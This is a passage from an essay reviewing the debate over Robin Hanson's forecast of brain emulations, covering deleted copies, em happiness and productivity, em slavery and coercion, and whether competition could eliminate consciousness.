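Alexander takes the idea further with a surgeon who sleeps well once. The hospital saves a copy of her as she wakes up, runs it until it tires, deletes it after the current operation and starts the saved copy again, so she never needs another night's sleep. But she can't learn anything from her patients, which is why firms couldn't staff every job this way. When a commenter at Econlib asked why anyone would leave an em running after a task, Hanson replied that in many jobs workers gradually learn useful things about customers, tools and suppliers.

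Spurs suit work that nobody needs to learn from. Even then, a clan might continue whichever copy had the most useful day. Colleagues would be annoyed by someone who kept forgetting what they had told her. Hanson's solution is to copy whole teams, who work together and then end or retire together.

### Would ems mind being ended?

Bostrom expects much the same practice and treats it as a casual form of death. *Superintelligence 18* summarises his chapter as saying that it would often be convenient to copy an em and later turn the copy off, "in a sense killing a person". Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who worked at Bostrom's institute, regards the practice as mass death. He told Hanson in an online exchange that he would rather have a future without any copy of himself than such a "death-filled" one.

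Hanson compares ending a spur to forgetting a party. Suppose a guest takes a drug at the start of the evening that will prevent him from remembering it. Towards the end, he could think that he is about to die, because nobody tomorrow will remember being him tonight, or that he'll be there tomorrow with a few hours missing. A spur near the end of her shift can think either way. Hanson predicts that she'll think only of the missing hours because competition selects for ems who can see it like that, "not because it's philosophically correct". An em who dreads being ended will refuse to make spurs, or her spurs will panic in their last minutes, so clients will hire a calmer clan.

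Some people already hold the view that Hanson's argument depends on. Holden Karnofsky writes in *What counts as death* that if someone vaporised him and created a copy elsewhere, he would think of it as teleporting and be fine with it. With billions of people to choose from, employers could probably find enough others who agree.

However, someone who agrees to have spurs may not be content to be one. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* observed that the easiest people to recruit would be egoists who don't identify with their copies and so don't care what happens to them. But each copy would also be an egoist, and would care a great deal about what happened to her. Firms would have to test how people behave as spurs, not just ask whether they consent.

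Spurs could face deletion calmly without sharing Hanson's view that it is like forgetting a party. Worker bees die defending their hive, and selection could equally favour ems who believe deletion is death and accept it willingly for the clan. Selection is therefore a much better guide to how spurs would behave than to what they would believe.

Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* doubts even the prediction about behaviour. The review calls ending copies a huge potential source of conflict because each spur would be a fully aware person. It concedes, though, that spurs would have too little time and energy to work out how to escape. If they don't resist for that reason, their obedience isn't evidence that they don't mind being ended.

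Hanson also suggests letting spurs retire at a very low speed, which he told Fitch makes people's objections much weaker. Slow ems are cheap to run, but Cora's clan would have 999 new retirees every day. If they ran at a thousandth of her working speed and hardware prices stayed the same, they would need as much hardware as the workers within three months of the clan's own time. At a millionth of her speed, the clan could continue for over two centuries before that happened, but each retired Cora would experience less than an hour for every century the clan lived through. Hanson also thinks ems would resent slow retirement, because slowness would be a mark of failure. He compares slow retirees to ghosts, who know little about current events and are ignored by everyone else.

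### Does it matter whether they mind?

If Hanson is right that spurs would end their shifts without distress, Alexander says in his *Book Review*, it is almost irrelevant whether the party comparison is correct, because ems who accept it will volunteer and the others will be outcompeted. That is true as a forecast. Hanson's reply to Armstrong was also about how ems would feel. He said that almost any competitive world contains a lot of death if we define death broadly, but that this needn't mean individuals often feel terror at it.

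Whether ending a spur wrongs her is a separate question, and selection makes her own answer less useful as evidence. If firms copy only people who don't object, we would hear no objections even if ending a spur seriously harmed her. The Reason review quotes Hanson's suggestion that ems might mock humans for "squeamishness regarding em death", but firms would have chosen those ems partly because they weren't squeamish about it.

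Still, some reasons to think the harm is small don't depend on what spurs say. Derek Parfit imagined a man who is copied by a machine and then learns that he himself has only days to live. *Never forget where you came from*, a set of lecture notes on Parfit's argument, says the copy isn't the same person as the man, but the man has as much reason to care about the copy's future as he would about his own. Psychological continuity justifies that concern. It consists of connections such as shared memories and intentions, which can hold to a greater or lesser degree. An hour-old spur of Cora shares nearly everything with the Cora who carries on. Her plans will go ahead, her husband won't lose his wife, and only the hour the spur spent reading contracts is lost.

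Someone who thinks that each stream of experience matters separately will reject this. On that view, the spur is a person who could have gone on living, and the existence of somebody very like her doesn't make up for her death. The party comparison can't settle the disagreement, because the guest lives on in the same body and loses only his memories. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* warns that many of our moral intuitions depend on assumptions about human nature that digital minds need not satisfy. One such assumption is that there is only ever one of each person, so our horror at killing may be a poor guide to whether deleting a spur is wrong.

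Parfit's view is much less reassuring about copies who have lived apart for a long time. In 1994, Hanson applied the party comparison to copies who run out of money and are evicted from their hardware, and said that such an em would lose only her experiences since the last copy was made. Those experiences may cover a morning, or ten years in which she has married, changed her opinions and made friends her clan has never met. A recession could evict millions of ems like her at once. Frequent backups would preserve their memories, but only if somebody could later afford to run them. Armstrong's word "death-filled" fits a world of such evictions far better than one in which spurs end after a two-hour shift.

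## Would the most productive emulations be happy?

Cora and her spurs spend more than 99 per cent of their waking hours on contracts, so how well their lives go depends mostly on how the work feels. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a section of chapter 11, Bostrom (2014) warns readers not to judge this by imagining themselves in the job. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but that tells us little about how an em would feel.

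Bostrom finds surveys of living people somewhat more relevant. Asked how happy they are on a scale from 1 to 4, people around the world give an average answer of 3.1. Asked how often they have recently had various good and bad feelings, they average about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. A country's average income makes only a modest difference, which is mildly encouraging about a population of poor ems. Bostrom uses these figures as a clue to how people feel during working hours, but they describe life in general. Most people wouldn't do their jobs without pay, so their working hours are probably less pleasant than the averages suggest. Ems might be happier at work, since employers would favour people who like work, and ems needn't be ill, injured or hungry.

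Bostrom thinks we could infer little about how an emulation feels from her circumstances. If mood is as easy to adjust as he expects, her owners will choose whichever mood gets the most work out of her.

Even if Hanson is right that engineers could change little in an em's mind, a firm could have considerable control over its mood by choosing when to save a copy. If Cora drafts best on a morning when she is slightly worried about a deadline, her clan can start every shift from a copy saved that morning.

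### Which mood gets the most work done?

If people in most times and places have been at least moderately happy, their happiness probably helped our ancestors survive and have children. Something similar might help ems, which is one reason to hope that they would be happy. Bostrom gives this argument little weight, because a disposition that suited hunter-gatherers on the savannah may not suit modified ems in virtual offices.

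He also suggests that cheerfulness may have spread because it made people more popular, by making them seem healthy, well liked and confident of the future. In that case, humans may be more cheerful than is useful for work, and an owner who cared only about output would make emulations less cheerful. Cheerful people might also spend energy on flights of fancy that most employers don't want. The best worker in most jobs might be someone sullen or anxious who thinks only about avoiding mistakes.

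To show how bad this could be, Bostrom imagines a worker running on a steep treadmill, gasping for air. Her next break, a little over 49 years away, will be her death, and she wishes she had never been born. He claims only that we can't rule out that em life would be like this. If it were, he thinks the em economy could be far worse than the poverty most humans used to live in.

No human-like mind could keep up full effort for 49 years. Hanson points out in *Alexander on Age of Em* that breaks raise output even in workers who are already motivated, and that a wandering mind helps people notice hidden problems and opportunities. The owner of a long-lived em would therefore have good reason to let her rest. This reasoning protects spurs much less, since they end before they need a break. An owner could replace one em working for 49 years with hundreds of thousands of spurs that each work at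 full effort for an hour. An hour of hard effort needn't be unpleasant, and people choose it for sport, but whether spurs would enjoy it again depends on the mood they start in.

Two groups of researchers have measured the effect of mood on output in call centres, and they got opposite results. *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* (2023) compared telesales workers' weekly reports of their happiness with their employer's records of their performance. Since good sales might also make people happy, the researchers used the weather to isolate the effect of mood. Gloomy days lowered workers' spirits more in call centres that were mostly glass than in those with almost no windows. The customers lived all over the country, so local weather shouldn't have affected how willing they were to buy. Happier workers sold more. According to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *How we feel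 matters at work* (2023), which describes a six-month study of 1,793 workers at British Telecom, productivity rose by about 12 per cent for each extra point of happiness.

In *Effect of mood and worker incentives on workplace productivity*, Coviello, Deserranno and colleagues also studied call-centre workers, whose firm encouraged them to fill in an online mood questionnaire every day. Workers on largely fixed pay got less done when they were in a better mood, and the effect was weaker among those paid by results. To check that mood was the cause, the researchers looked separately at mood changes caused by the weather and by whether the local sports team had played or won the day before, and got the same result both times.

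The difference may come from how the workers were paid. Someone on a fixed wage can be in a good mood without working any harder, while pay by results gives her a reason to put that mood to use. Cheerfulness may also help with selling because customers respond to it. That would fit Bostrom's suggestion that cheerfulness is useful mainly for its effect on others, and it would mean that competition is less likely to favor cheerful ems for work done alone, such as checking contracts.

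We can't tell from either study which mood would make ems most productive. Both measured ordinary ups and downs in people hired in the usual way. Neither compared contentment with constant dread or included workers chosen from billions for their output. But the studies give some reason to think that the most productive mood depends on the job and how it pays, in which case ems in different trades would have quite different inner lives.

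An em firm could test how mood affects work directly, rather than relying on the weather to change its workers' moods. It could start a hundred copies of Cora in each of ten moods, give them all the same contracts and compare the results. Even small differences would matter, because clans would compete on very thin profit margins. If Coras in one mood did 2 per cent more work than the others, they could take over the trade, whether that mood was joy or dread.

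### Is a poor em like a slave?

Bostrom also worries that ems might live much like slaves even if nobody owned them, and that employers might select people who like living that way. He notes that an outcome could be deeply objectionable even if every worker in it were constantly pleased.

Hanson replied in the discussion under *Superintelligence 18* that "having a low wage is just not like being a slave". He wrote that nearly all humans who ever lived were poor, and that a typical poor person did not live as slaves did. Another participant asked what the difference was, since poor people also had to do work they hated, and slaves were sometimes better housed. Hanson answered that most poor people in history weren't employees. That is true of peasants who farmed for themselves, but an em has no land to live off. She has to rent hardware, and would nearly always earn the rent by working for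 someone else.

Hanson gives a better answer in *The Future of Slavery*. He treats slavery as the ownership of control over a worker's pain, actions and income, which would normally belong to the worker. An owner may keep full control of all three, as on a slave galley or a cotton plantation. He may instead let the slave decide how to do her work and keep part of her earnings, or let her choose her own job and home in return for a regular payment. These looser arrangements resemble ordinary employment and debt, and Hanson says the main difference is how easily the worker can change jobs. A free em could also leave a bad job without finding another, by running more slowly and paying less rent, while a slave would need her owner's permission to do so.

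As evidence that competition doesn't generally produce slavery, Hanson says that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common. He puts them at about 10 per cent of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. The figure for the South is wrong. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, points out that slaves made up at least 25 per cent of the population in the Southern states, and as much as 57 per cent in South Carolina.

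The fact that most people in history weren't slaves is a poor guide to ems, given Hanson's own explanation for it. Most slaves were captured in war, and owners seldom raised new ones from birth because interest rates were too high to justify feeding a child for years before it could work. Copying an em avoids that wait. Hanson accepts that if slavery were legal and even one productive em were enslaved, her copies could fill every job in which slaves were more profitable.

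He does expect the first ems to have some protection, because they would be scanned from volunteers in a world that forbade slavery. Those volunteers wouldn't have agreed to a scan if they expected to become slaves. He admits that attitudes might change later.

Bryan Caplan argued at Econlib that modern workers would make much more money for an owner as slaves than for an employer as free workers, because the threat to quit has "massive distributional effects" and lets free workers keep more of what they produce. But in a subsistence economy, an em's owner would have little to take. The owner could keep whatever part of Cora's wage neither paid for hardware nor improved her work, but Hanson expects competition to eliminate that part eventually. A commenter on *The Future of Slavery* added that if ems earned only 0.1 per cent more than they cost to run, a guard costing 0.1 per cent would use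 up the whole profit. Over the long run, then, slavery would pay mainly if coercion made ems produce more.

### Would terror make ems work harder?

Hanson says ems need not suffer hunger, pain or sudden death. Caplan asked why the people who made ems wouldn't threaten them with these things, and carry out the threats so that other ems believed them. Hanson had argued in *The Age of Em* that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain, which suggests it doesn't work well. Caplan answered that free workers would quit if employers used pain. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and they feared execution if they didn't produce a bomb quickly.

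Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had never ruled out slavery among ems, and had said only that we lack good reasons to expect most of them to be slaves. He pointed out that forced labourers in Stalin's Russia and Nazi Germany weren't known for their productivity. He said research on motivation shows that threats of pain help only with the most routine physical work, and that employers who want creativity, careful thought or initiative mostly use other methods. He thinks the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today. He says pain does not drive these people, and he doubts that torture would make them more productive overall in the long run.

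Caplan replied at Econlib, "If they're not free to quit, I think exactly that." He said that the research covered workers who could leave, and that the labour camps were unproductive because their main purpose was to crush hated enemies. He also said that past slave owners often used rewards as well as punishments because they didn't know how much each slave could do. An owner who threatens to kill everyone whose output is below the 90th percentile has to kill nine slaves in ten, including many who did their best.

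Caplan (2016) described how the owner of an em could find out what she was capable of. The owner would make a few dozen copies of her, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and record what they achieved. He would then threaten every other copy with horrible pain unless she did as well. Caplan doesn't find this terrible, because he thinks ems wouldn't be conscious and would feel "no more pain than paper in a paper-shredder". He also thinks humans would be safe and fabulously rich.

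Hanson found some support for both sides in the economics of slavery. Owners generally used full control for simple tasks such as rowing, mining and picking cotton. Slaves with complex jobs had more freedom, rarely suffered pain and could sometimes save enough to buy their liberty. But Hanson accepts that plantation slaves plausibly produced more under the threat of pain, even though it made their lives worse. He had also considered that plantation owners might have kept such tight control because slaves couldn't borrow the money to buy their freedom. Hansen replied that the South had well-developed credit markets for buying slaves. That makes Hanson's preferred explanation, that full control was especially productive on plantations, somewhat more likely.

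This is a large concession, because it means that the most productive way to treat people can be cruel even when their minds are unaltered. Hanson's optimism therefore depends on most em jobs being unlike picking cotton. He expects them to be complex, with plenty of opportunity for sabotage, though he grants that full control would probably be more efficient in some jobs.

Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, doubted that owners would know as much as Caplan supposed. They could learn an em's true ability only if her tasks stayed much the same for long periods of her own time. A human owner who checked in once a day would see a typical em every three or four of her years, so she would be about as closely supervised as a sailor on one of the longest voyages a few centuries ago. Em managers could watch more closely, but McCluskey expected them to sympathise with their workers. That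 expectation isn't very reassuring, because plantation owners, as Caplan observed, picked overseers for their lack of sympathy, and an em firm would need to find only one suitable overseer and copy him.

Two readers at Econlib disagreed about whether coercion improves work. Hesse Kassel argued that slaves should be at least as productive as free workers, because their owner can use every reward open to an employer and can also use threats. John Hare had employed a man on work release from prison. Any complaint could have sent him back to his cell, and he was less productive than he was later as a free employee. Hare thought this was because the man couldn't risk disagreeing with his boss. One case proves little, but it suggests a flaw in Kassel's argument. Even if an owner offers rewards and promises not to punish honest disagreement, a worker who knows he can still punish her may keep quiet.

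Caplan's Soviet example is no stronger. It shows that frightened people can do difficult intellectual work, but not that fear made them better at it. The scientists worked fast, but the American project had already built the same kind of bomb with scientists who could leave, and Soviet spies had passed on much of its design.

His procedure for setting quotas is more troubling, but it suits some jobs much better than others. An owner can easily count the standard forms a copy of Cora fills in. But if she drafts an unusual contract, he may not learn for ten years whether she missed something, and fear of pain would give her a reason to hide her doubts. The jobs most open to coercion are short, repetitive and easy to check. Such jobs also suit spurs, which Hanson expects to do most of the work. Looking only at today's most productive people could therefore lead us to overestimate how happy the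 average em would be.

On the other hand, firms that rely on spurs need workers who don't mind being ended. Threatening to delete such workers would achieve nothing, so their owners would have to rely on pain. But Caplan's own view of docility gives owners less reason to inflict it. He says docile slaves are more profitable because nobody has to spend resources on torturing and scaring them, so owners who could find talented people willing to do as they were told would have little use for torture. Hanson argues in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility would matter as much as Caplan thinks only if slaves rebelled often and at great cost. Frequent rebellion and extreme docility are both serious disadvantages, so free ems might well outcompete slaves.

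### Does competition settle the answer?

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson describes the main disagreement as whether competition tends to produce hell unless something like strong moral feeling prevents it. The evidence supports neither that view nor its opposite. Competition would push each trade towards whichever mood and treatment got the most work done for the money. Whether that made ems happy would depend on how human-like minds work, and nobody has tested such minds under anything like these conditions.

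Ems who are at least fairly content seem likely to do better at work that needs judgement and initiative, because fear discourages people from admitting mistakes and the best people at such work today seem mostly to want to do it. In routine work that is easy to check, the most productive ems seem about as likely to be in a grim mood as a pleasant one. If most ems did routine work, the average em could be unhappy even if the best lawyers and engineers enjoyed their jobs.

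Letting ems end their own lives would set some limit on the misery. Bostrom suggests an "escape hatch" that would let them choose death if their lives became permanently worse than not existing, and he would also like someone to be able to intervene if things went badly wrong. The hatch would also stop Caplan's owner from threatening an em with years of pain, because she could end her life as soon as the pain started, so he would try to take away her means of doing so. Even free ems might not be safe, because a clan whose members left unbearable jobs would lose work to one whose members stayed. After enough rounds of copying, many of the remaining ems might be people who would never use the hatch, however bad things became.

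## Would competition remove what makes minds valuable?

An em who never uses the escape hatch could be very unhappy, but it would still be conscious. Bostrom's worst case in chapter 11 is a world where competition has eliminated conscious beings. He thinks the danger would grow in the long run, as ems gave way to other kinds of machine intelligence. Pleasure and pain might disappear first. They motivate animals, but a complex artificial agent might work better from an explicit statement of how much each possible outcome is worth, without anything like feeling good or bad. Consciousness might disappear next, either because engineers built unconscious AI from scratch or because ems went through so many upgrades that they no longer resembled the people they came from.

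### Taking a mind apart

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how this could happen to ems. Suppose neuroscientists learn to isolate particular functions of an em's brain, such as arithmetic or language, and to connect modules from different ems. At first the modules need training before they work well together. Modules that follow a common standard need less training and so are more productive, which leads the standard to spread. Ems can then buy abilities instead of maintaining their own.

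Cora might start by sending her calculations to an arithmetic module. She might later hire a language module, because it drafts clauses better than she does and costs less than the part of her brain that used to draft them. Eventually she might hire an executive module to read her goals and manage her affairs. Each purchase lets her do more work for the same money. Bostrom compares ems who prefer to do this work themselves to people who knit their own cardigans. If resources flow from less efficient ems to more efficient ones, these hobbyists will lose out over time.

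In *Superintelligence 18*'s summary, ems become less distinct as individuals as they outsource more of their thinking. Eventually there may be no minds like ours, only modules exchanging services. Such a society, which Bostrom calls "a Disneyland without children", could be far more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, with "nobody there to benefit".

Bostrom doesn't predict this outcome. He allows that an arithmetic module might have to be tailored to a particular language module, and both of them to a particular executive module. Outsourcing would then hardly work at all, and the most efficient workers might still be whole minds organised much like ours. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of that, and thinks our kind of mind may be the best design only for something made of neurons.

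Peter McCluskey explains in *Ems Evolve* (2017) why a gradual loss would be harder to prevent than a sudden one. If whatever we value about minds disappeared in one identifiable step, people who cared about it could refuse to take that step. But what we value may consist of many small features. Giving up a millionth of them to double the rest seems like a good trade. The next offer looks just as good, and after 700,000 such trades a person has lost 70 per cent of the features she started with. McCluskey says he already leaves navigation to a GPS and might leave his blog to an AI next. He takes a little comfort from the very last trade, since someone with a single valued feature left would have little selfish reason to give it up, although by then she would have lost nearly all the others.

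### Why evolution is no guarantee

Bostrom argues that evolution is not the same as progress, so competition among ems might not preserve consciousness, love and music, even though competition among our ancestors produced them. A trait that spread in the past must have helped its bearers survive or reproduce, or at least done little harm, in the conditions of the time. When conditions change, selection can remove it. Many cave fish are blind although their ancestors could see, because eyes use energy and are useless in the dark.

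Bostrom suggests that cheerfulness spread because it made people popular. Humour and artistic talent may also have spread partly because they helped people attract partners and allies. Ems could lose such traits because they have less need to impress anyone. A client who wants to know how well Cora works can look up the records of a million other Coras, which don't depend on how witty she is.

We can't tell from this argument which traits ems would lose, because that depends on what each trait costs to run and what it contributes to their work. Scott Alexander and Hanson disagree about this.

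### Towards the Ascended Economy

In his *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*, Alexander reaches a conclusion close to Bostrom's without assuming that anyone takes a mind apart. He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, and the chief executive wants a yacht. The batteries go into a car that a mother uses to take her child to soccer practice.

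Now suppose the company replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with an algorithm that searches for better designs, and its chief executive with a program that runs businesses. Each change raises profits. Automated banks then replace the shareholders, and firms that need batteries for trucks carrying raw materials replace the mother as customers. If every company did this, the economy could go on opening mines, building factories and perhaps conquering other planets without serving any human purpose. Alexander calls this the Ascended Economy, a name he draws from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land. Alexander says Land doesn't regard it as a dystopia, but Alexander calls it "utterly pointless".

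Alexander places ems partway along a spectrum between our world and that one. They have already lost their biological bodies and the normal way of having children, and further along they would lose leisure. He thinks a few of the limited tweaks Hanson allows could take them most of the rest of the way.

Hanson suggests that ems might use tweaks to weaken their sexual desire, with effects like castration and perhaps an on-off switch, because sex takes time and they don't need it to reproduce. Alexander, a psychiatrist, says he could already do this with a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil, and he expects the tweak to arrive almost as soon as the em era begins.

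Alexander also expects employers to keep every em on stimulants all the time. Drugs such as Adderall help people concentrate, but they can be addictive and bad for the body. An em has no body to damage, and her firm could restore her from a backup if the drug harmed her mind. It could also limit the drug's effect to the brain regions where it was useful. If Cora's thoughts drifted from her contracts to philosophy, her firm could raise her dose instead of deleting her.

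The most disturbing tweak would give employers control of their workers' reward centres. Surgeons can already stimulate these parts of the brain directly, and doing so in an em would take only a line of code. Alexander considers being controlled this way a more abject condition than slavery. An employer who combined it with stimulants could have workers who never thought, or wanted to think, about anything except their current task.

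Most people might refuse such changes, but employers could copy the few who accepted. New changes would also be easy to test. Alexander points out that researchers could run trials on thousands of copies of the same person and reload any who died. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* thought ems facing the em equivalent of starvation would consent to extensive experiments on their minds in return for little more than a promise not to be left in abject pain.

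Alexander sees "almost no interesting difference" between a world that made full use of these tweaks and the Ascended Economy. He isn't sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious, since they would do nothing interesting with their consciousness. But neither permanent concentration nor an employer's control of someone's reward centres gives us a reason to think that experience has stopped. A surgeon can think about nothing but a difficult operation for hours, and nobody doubts that she is conscious. Permanent concentration would make a life very narrow, and no employer should have that control, but such a life might even be pleasant if the employer used the control generously. Bostrom's modules are a more direct threat to consciousness, because they change how the mind is organised.

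### Would anyone be left to benefit?

Many readers of the review doubted that an economy could lose its connection to humans. One of them, Graeme, argued that companies might replace their managers and investors but couldn't replace billions of consumers. Even if nearly everyone became economically irrelevant, a few million extremely rich owners would still want things.

Alexander largely accepts this in his follow-up, *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He can imagine an exception in which one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses the robots to produce steel. If each took the other's product as payment, both could keep expanding even if nobody else wanted steel or robots. But he doubts that anyone would finance such a loop on purpose. The first companies have to sell to humans, later companies sell to those companies, and so on, so every company should ultimately serve some human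 demand. Similarly, humans should ultimately own all the shares. He thinks things could still go wrong by accident. If a hundred layers of companies separated a mine from any human customer, and each layer served the next slightly imperfectly, the mine might end up doing something no human wanted.

Alexander also considers a philanthropist who sets up an automated foundation to support mathematics. If it held 0.1 per cent of the world's money, nearly all of the economy would still serve humans. Bostrom's clan model suggests this might not last. Suppose an automated fund starts with 0.1 per cent of all capital and reinvests its entire return of 10 per cent a year. Humans own the rest but spend half their return, so their capital grows by 5 per cent a year. After about 150 years, the fund owns as much as all humans put together. If capital doubled every month and humans spent half the gain,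 the fund would catch up in about two years.

Humans would still get richer throughout. As long as they survived and kept their property, someone would benefit, even if most economic activity was pointless. Alexander imagines an economy so large compared with its customers that it brings them glacier water from Pluto. The world would be as empty as Bostrom fears only if humans also died out or lost their property.

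Alexander doesn't expect the future to look like this, because he thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause much more abrupt changes first. He claims only that something like an Ascended Economy would follow from Hanson's assumptions if human-like ems were not an important part of the workforce.

### Repairing a mind or rebuilding it

Hanson replied that human-like ems would be important workers, because the human traits Alexander expects employers to remove are useful. He accused Alexander of having "too little respect for the functionality of human behaviors and mind design". The parts of our minds arose because they helped our ancestors compete. They wouldn't suit em work perfectly, but Hanson thinks it would make more sense to repair and repurpose them than to replace most of them.

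Two of his examples are rest and wandering attention, which help people do good work. He adds that workers who concentrate only on their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who also build relationships and pay attention to office politics. Love and sex can help people form and keep such relationships, so an employer who suppressed them might get a worse worker.

Hanson also thinks Alexander finds value in people only when they aren't working. He calls this ironic, because Alexander has a demanding full-time job and still writes long, careful essays. Hanson doubts that drugs to make Alexander forget sex and concentrate harder would make him much more productive overall. He thinks many copies of Alexander would be useful in an em economy "pretty much just as he is". Hanson also says most of the people we admire are workaholics, so he can't accept that we would find no value in ems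 who are equally devoted to their work.

In the book, Hanson predicts that ems would be unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, because the brain is so complex, but that they might well lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting. He expects the most deeply entrenched features to last longest, including those that support social life and those we share with most mammals. Most researchers who study the question now think other mammals are probably conscious. If they are, consciousness should be among the last features ems lose.

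This is a good reply to Alexander's claim that employers would quickly reduce ems to something inhuman, but it is less convincing for spurs. Cora needs to get on with her colleagues for years, while a copy who works alone for an hour and then ends doesn't need friendship or office politics. Her firm could give stimulants only to her spurs, so that the original Cora kept learning and noticing things. Since spurs would do most of the work, most working hours might look much as Alexander describes, though spurs in teams would still need some social abilities.

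Office politics is also a weak example because it can help one worker get ahead of another without helping the firm. An employer who chose which ems to copy would have reason to remove any social skill that was useful only for winning promotion.

In his reply, Hanson says he isn't offering "any long term assurances" and that it is reasonable to worry about what we will lose. He claims only that thoughtless workers wouldn't be the most productive in the early em era. The unconscious economy Bostrom describes mostly comes later, so both of them could be right.

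### A saving of 10 per cent

A reader commenting on Hanson's reply argued that even small changes could transform an industry. Suppose researchers modify one em so that she does the same work with 10 per cent less processing. Employers would have good reason to prefer her, and her copies could take over the whole industry. If each copy paid the researchers 5 per cent of her wages as a licence fee, they would collect 5 per cent of the industry's wages until somebody produced a better em. That much money would attract many people to such research, and progress would be fast.

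Hanson's own estimate supports the first part of this argument. He estimates that the best person at a task would be only about 3 per cent ahead of the second best. If hardware made up at least half of an em's cost, using 10 per cent less of it would cut her total cost by at least 5 per cent, so a modified copy of the second-best worker could displace the best. Ten successive cuts of this size would leave an em with about a third of her original hardware.

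But even if people looked hard for savings, as the objection shows they would, they might not find them in the parts of the mind we care about. The first savings might come from simulating each cell with less computation, or from leaving out circuits that control digestion, and nobody would miss those. The danger comes when the harmless savings run out and the next 10 per cent has to come from something like curiosity or affection. Hanson and Alexander disagree about whether such traits could be cut without making the em worse at her job.

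*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to an earlier essay by Alexander about competition, argues more hopefully that niceness can win if we make one or two small changes to his assumptions, such as supposing that people are 95 per cent selfish instead of completely selfish. This may well be true of humans, since nobody chooses which of them to copy. But em firms would choose which minds to copy, so the unselfish 5 per cent would last only if it helped with the work or cost the firm almost nothing.

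### Could engineers separate the parts, and how soon?

Evidence from brain damage gives some support to both sides. A stroke can destroy much of a person's language while leaving her able to calculate, so some mental functions must be at least partly separate. But Bostrom's scenario also requires a firm to take the language circuits out of one brain and make them work in another, although each set of circuits developed along with the rest of its own brain. No one knows whether that is possible. Hanson's assumption that engineers could make only limited tweaks seems reasonable for the first ems, since engineers could build an em without understanding how the brain is organised.

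The claim that the brain is too complicated to reorganise seems less reasonable after the thousand years or more of research that typical ems could fit into the em era. Their experiments would speed up along with their thinking, since an em studying other ems' brains could run a ten-year study in under four days. Modern neuroscience is little more than a century old. Hanson would have to believe that the claim would still hold after at least ten times as much research, on subjects whose every cell the researchers could record and alter.

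Small disadvantages could also add up quickly. McCluskey thinks the instructions an em needs in order to value fun would take very little storage compared with the rest of her intelligence, but he warns that even a tiny disadvantage can matter a great deal over enough rounds of reproduction. Suppose ems who value fun leave 0.1 per cent fewer copies in each round than ems who don't. After 1,000 rounds, the ratio of their numbers to their rivals' would be 37 per cent of its starting value, and after 10,000 rounds it would be less than one 20,000th. If firms decided which ems to copy every working day, as ems experience it, typical ems would go through 10,000 rounds in ten calendar days.

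Those ten days would feel like 27 years to the ems. This is why McCluskey isn't very worried about changes to existing ems. In *Ems Evolve* he expects each change to bring only a small gain in efficiency, which would give the fastest ems plenty of time to notice and react, though humans would have much less.

Even if nobody could ever take a brain apart, ems would still have to compete with AI that wasn't based on brains. Bostrom thinks consciousness is most likely to be lost with this kind of AI, because it could be organised very differently from a human mind. Hanson's argument for repairing minds doesn't apply to such AI, which never had a human mind to repair. He avoids this problem in his forecast by assuming that other AI is still far behind humans when ems arrive. His reply therefore gives us fairly good reason to expect recognisable people early in the em era, but very little reason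 to expect them later.

### Does consciousness do any work?

If consciousness is necessary for some kinds of work, competition would tend to preserve it. If it is only a by-product of how human brains do that work, competition might not act against it directly, but nothing would protect it once engineers found a cheaper method.

The usual argument that an em would be conscious doesn't settle this. If surgeons replaced a woman's neurons one at a time with artificial ones that sent exactly the same signals, she would behave just as before and never report any change in her experience. It seems unlikely that her consciousness would fade without her noticing, so a faithful copy of all those signals is probably conscious too. But this argument depends on the signals staying the same, so it no longer applies once an em has replaced half her mind with modules. She might still say she was conscious,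 but perhaps only because her language module came from someone who used to say so.

Scientific theories of consciousness give different answers. According to global workspace theory, we are conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. On that view consciousness is useful, and Bostrom's modules might still need it to coordinate their work. The conscious mind might then be a whole network of modules rather than an individual like Cora. If the modules could work just as well by exchanging information in pairs, there might be no consciousness at all.

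Integrated information theory instead ties consciousness to the physical structure of a system, not to the program it runs. Its supporters conclude that ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness, whatever they simulate. If so, ems on such computers would never have been conscious, so competition couldn't remove their consciousness. Experiments designed to test these theories against each other haven't settled which is right.

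Caplan, who also expects ems to be unconscious from the start, objects in a 2016 Econlib post that Hanson's whole analysis tacitly assumes ems are just as human as we are. He argues that if Hanson were really agnostic, about half of his book would have covered biological humans, instead of about 2 per cent.

Losing consciousness at the moment of scanning would be harder to reverse than losing it through later changes. McCluskey suggests that we might safely wait until unconscious versions of existing ems made up 1 per cent of the population before suppressing them, because they would spread slowly. But if every em were unconscious, waiting wouldn't work, because ems can multiply so much faster than humans.

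### New minds inside the economy

In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), Alexander suggests that an economy of unconscious agents might eventually produce new minds. He argues that agents under extreme competition would have to do whatever was most productive or go extinct. Their behaviour would become so predictable that, from far enough away, it would look more like a new set of physical laws than like business.

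Simple laws can produce complicated patterns. In Conway's Game of Life, a computer simulation, a few fixed rules decide which squares on a grid are filled at each step, and some arrangements of squares make copies of themselves. Alexander imagines that patterns of economic activity might do the same. The agents would still do whatever paid best, without knowing they were part of a pattern. But patterns that copied themselves could evolve, and might one day become intelligent. These creatures would live inside the economy as we live inside physics, and their scientists might study its laws without learning that those laws had once been business decisions.

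Alexander calls this a "very faint glimmer of hope", and says he should have written the second half of the essay as science fiction. It does show that unconscious parts can make up a conscious whole, as neurons do. But very few sets of rules produce anything that copies itself, and life on Earth took billions of years to get from its first replicators to human minds. Alexander also recognises that the new creatures might eventually build a competitive economy of their own and lose everything they valued in the same way.

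## Is a life at subsistence worth living?

Even if ems remain conscious and feel no worse at work than most of us do, they would still be poor, and many of Hanson's readers would condemn his future for that alone. How bad that would be depends on what poverty means for an em.

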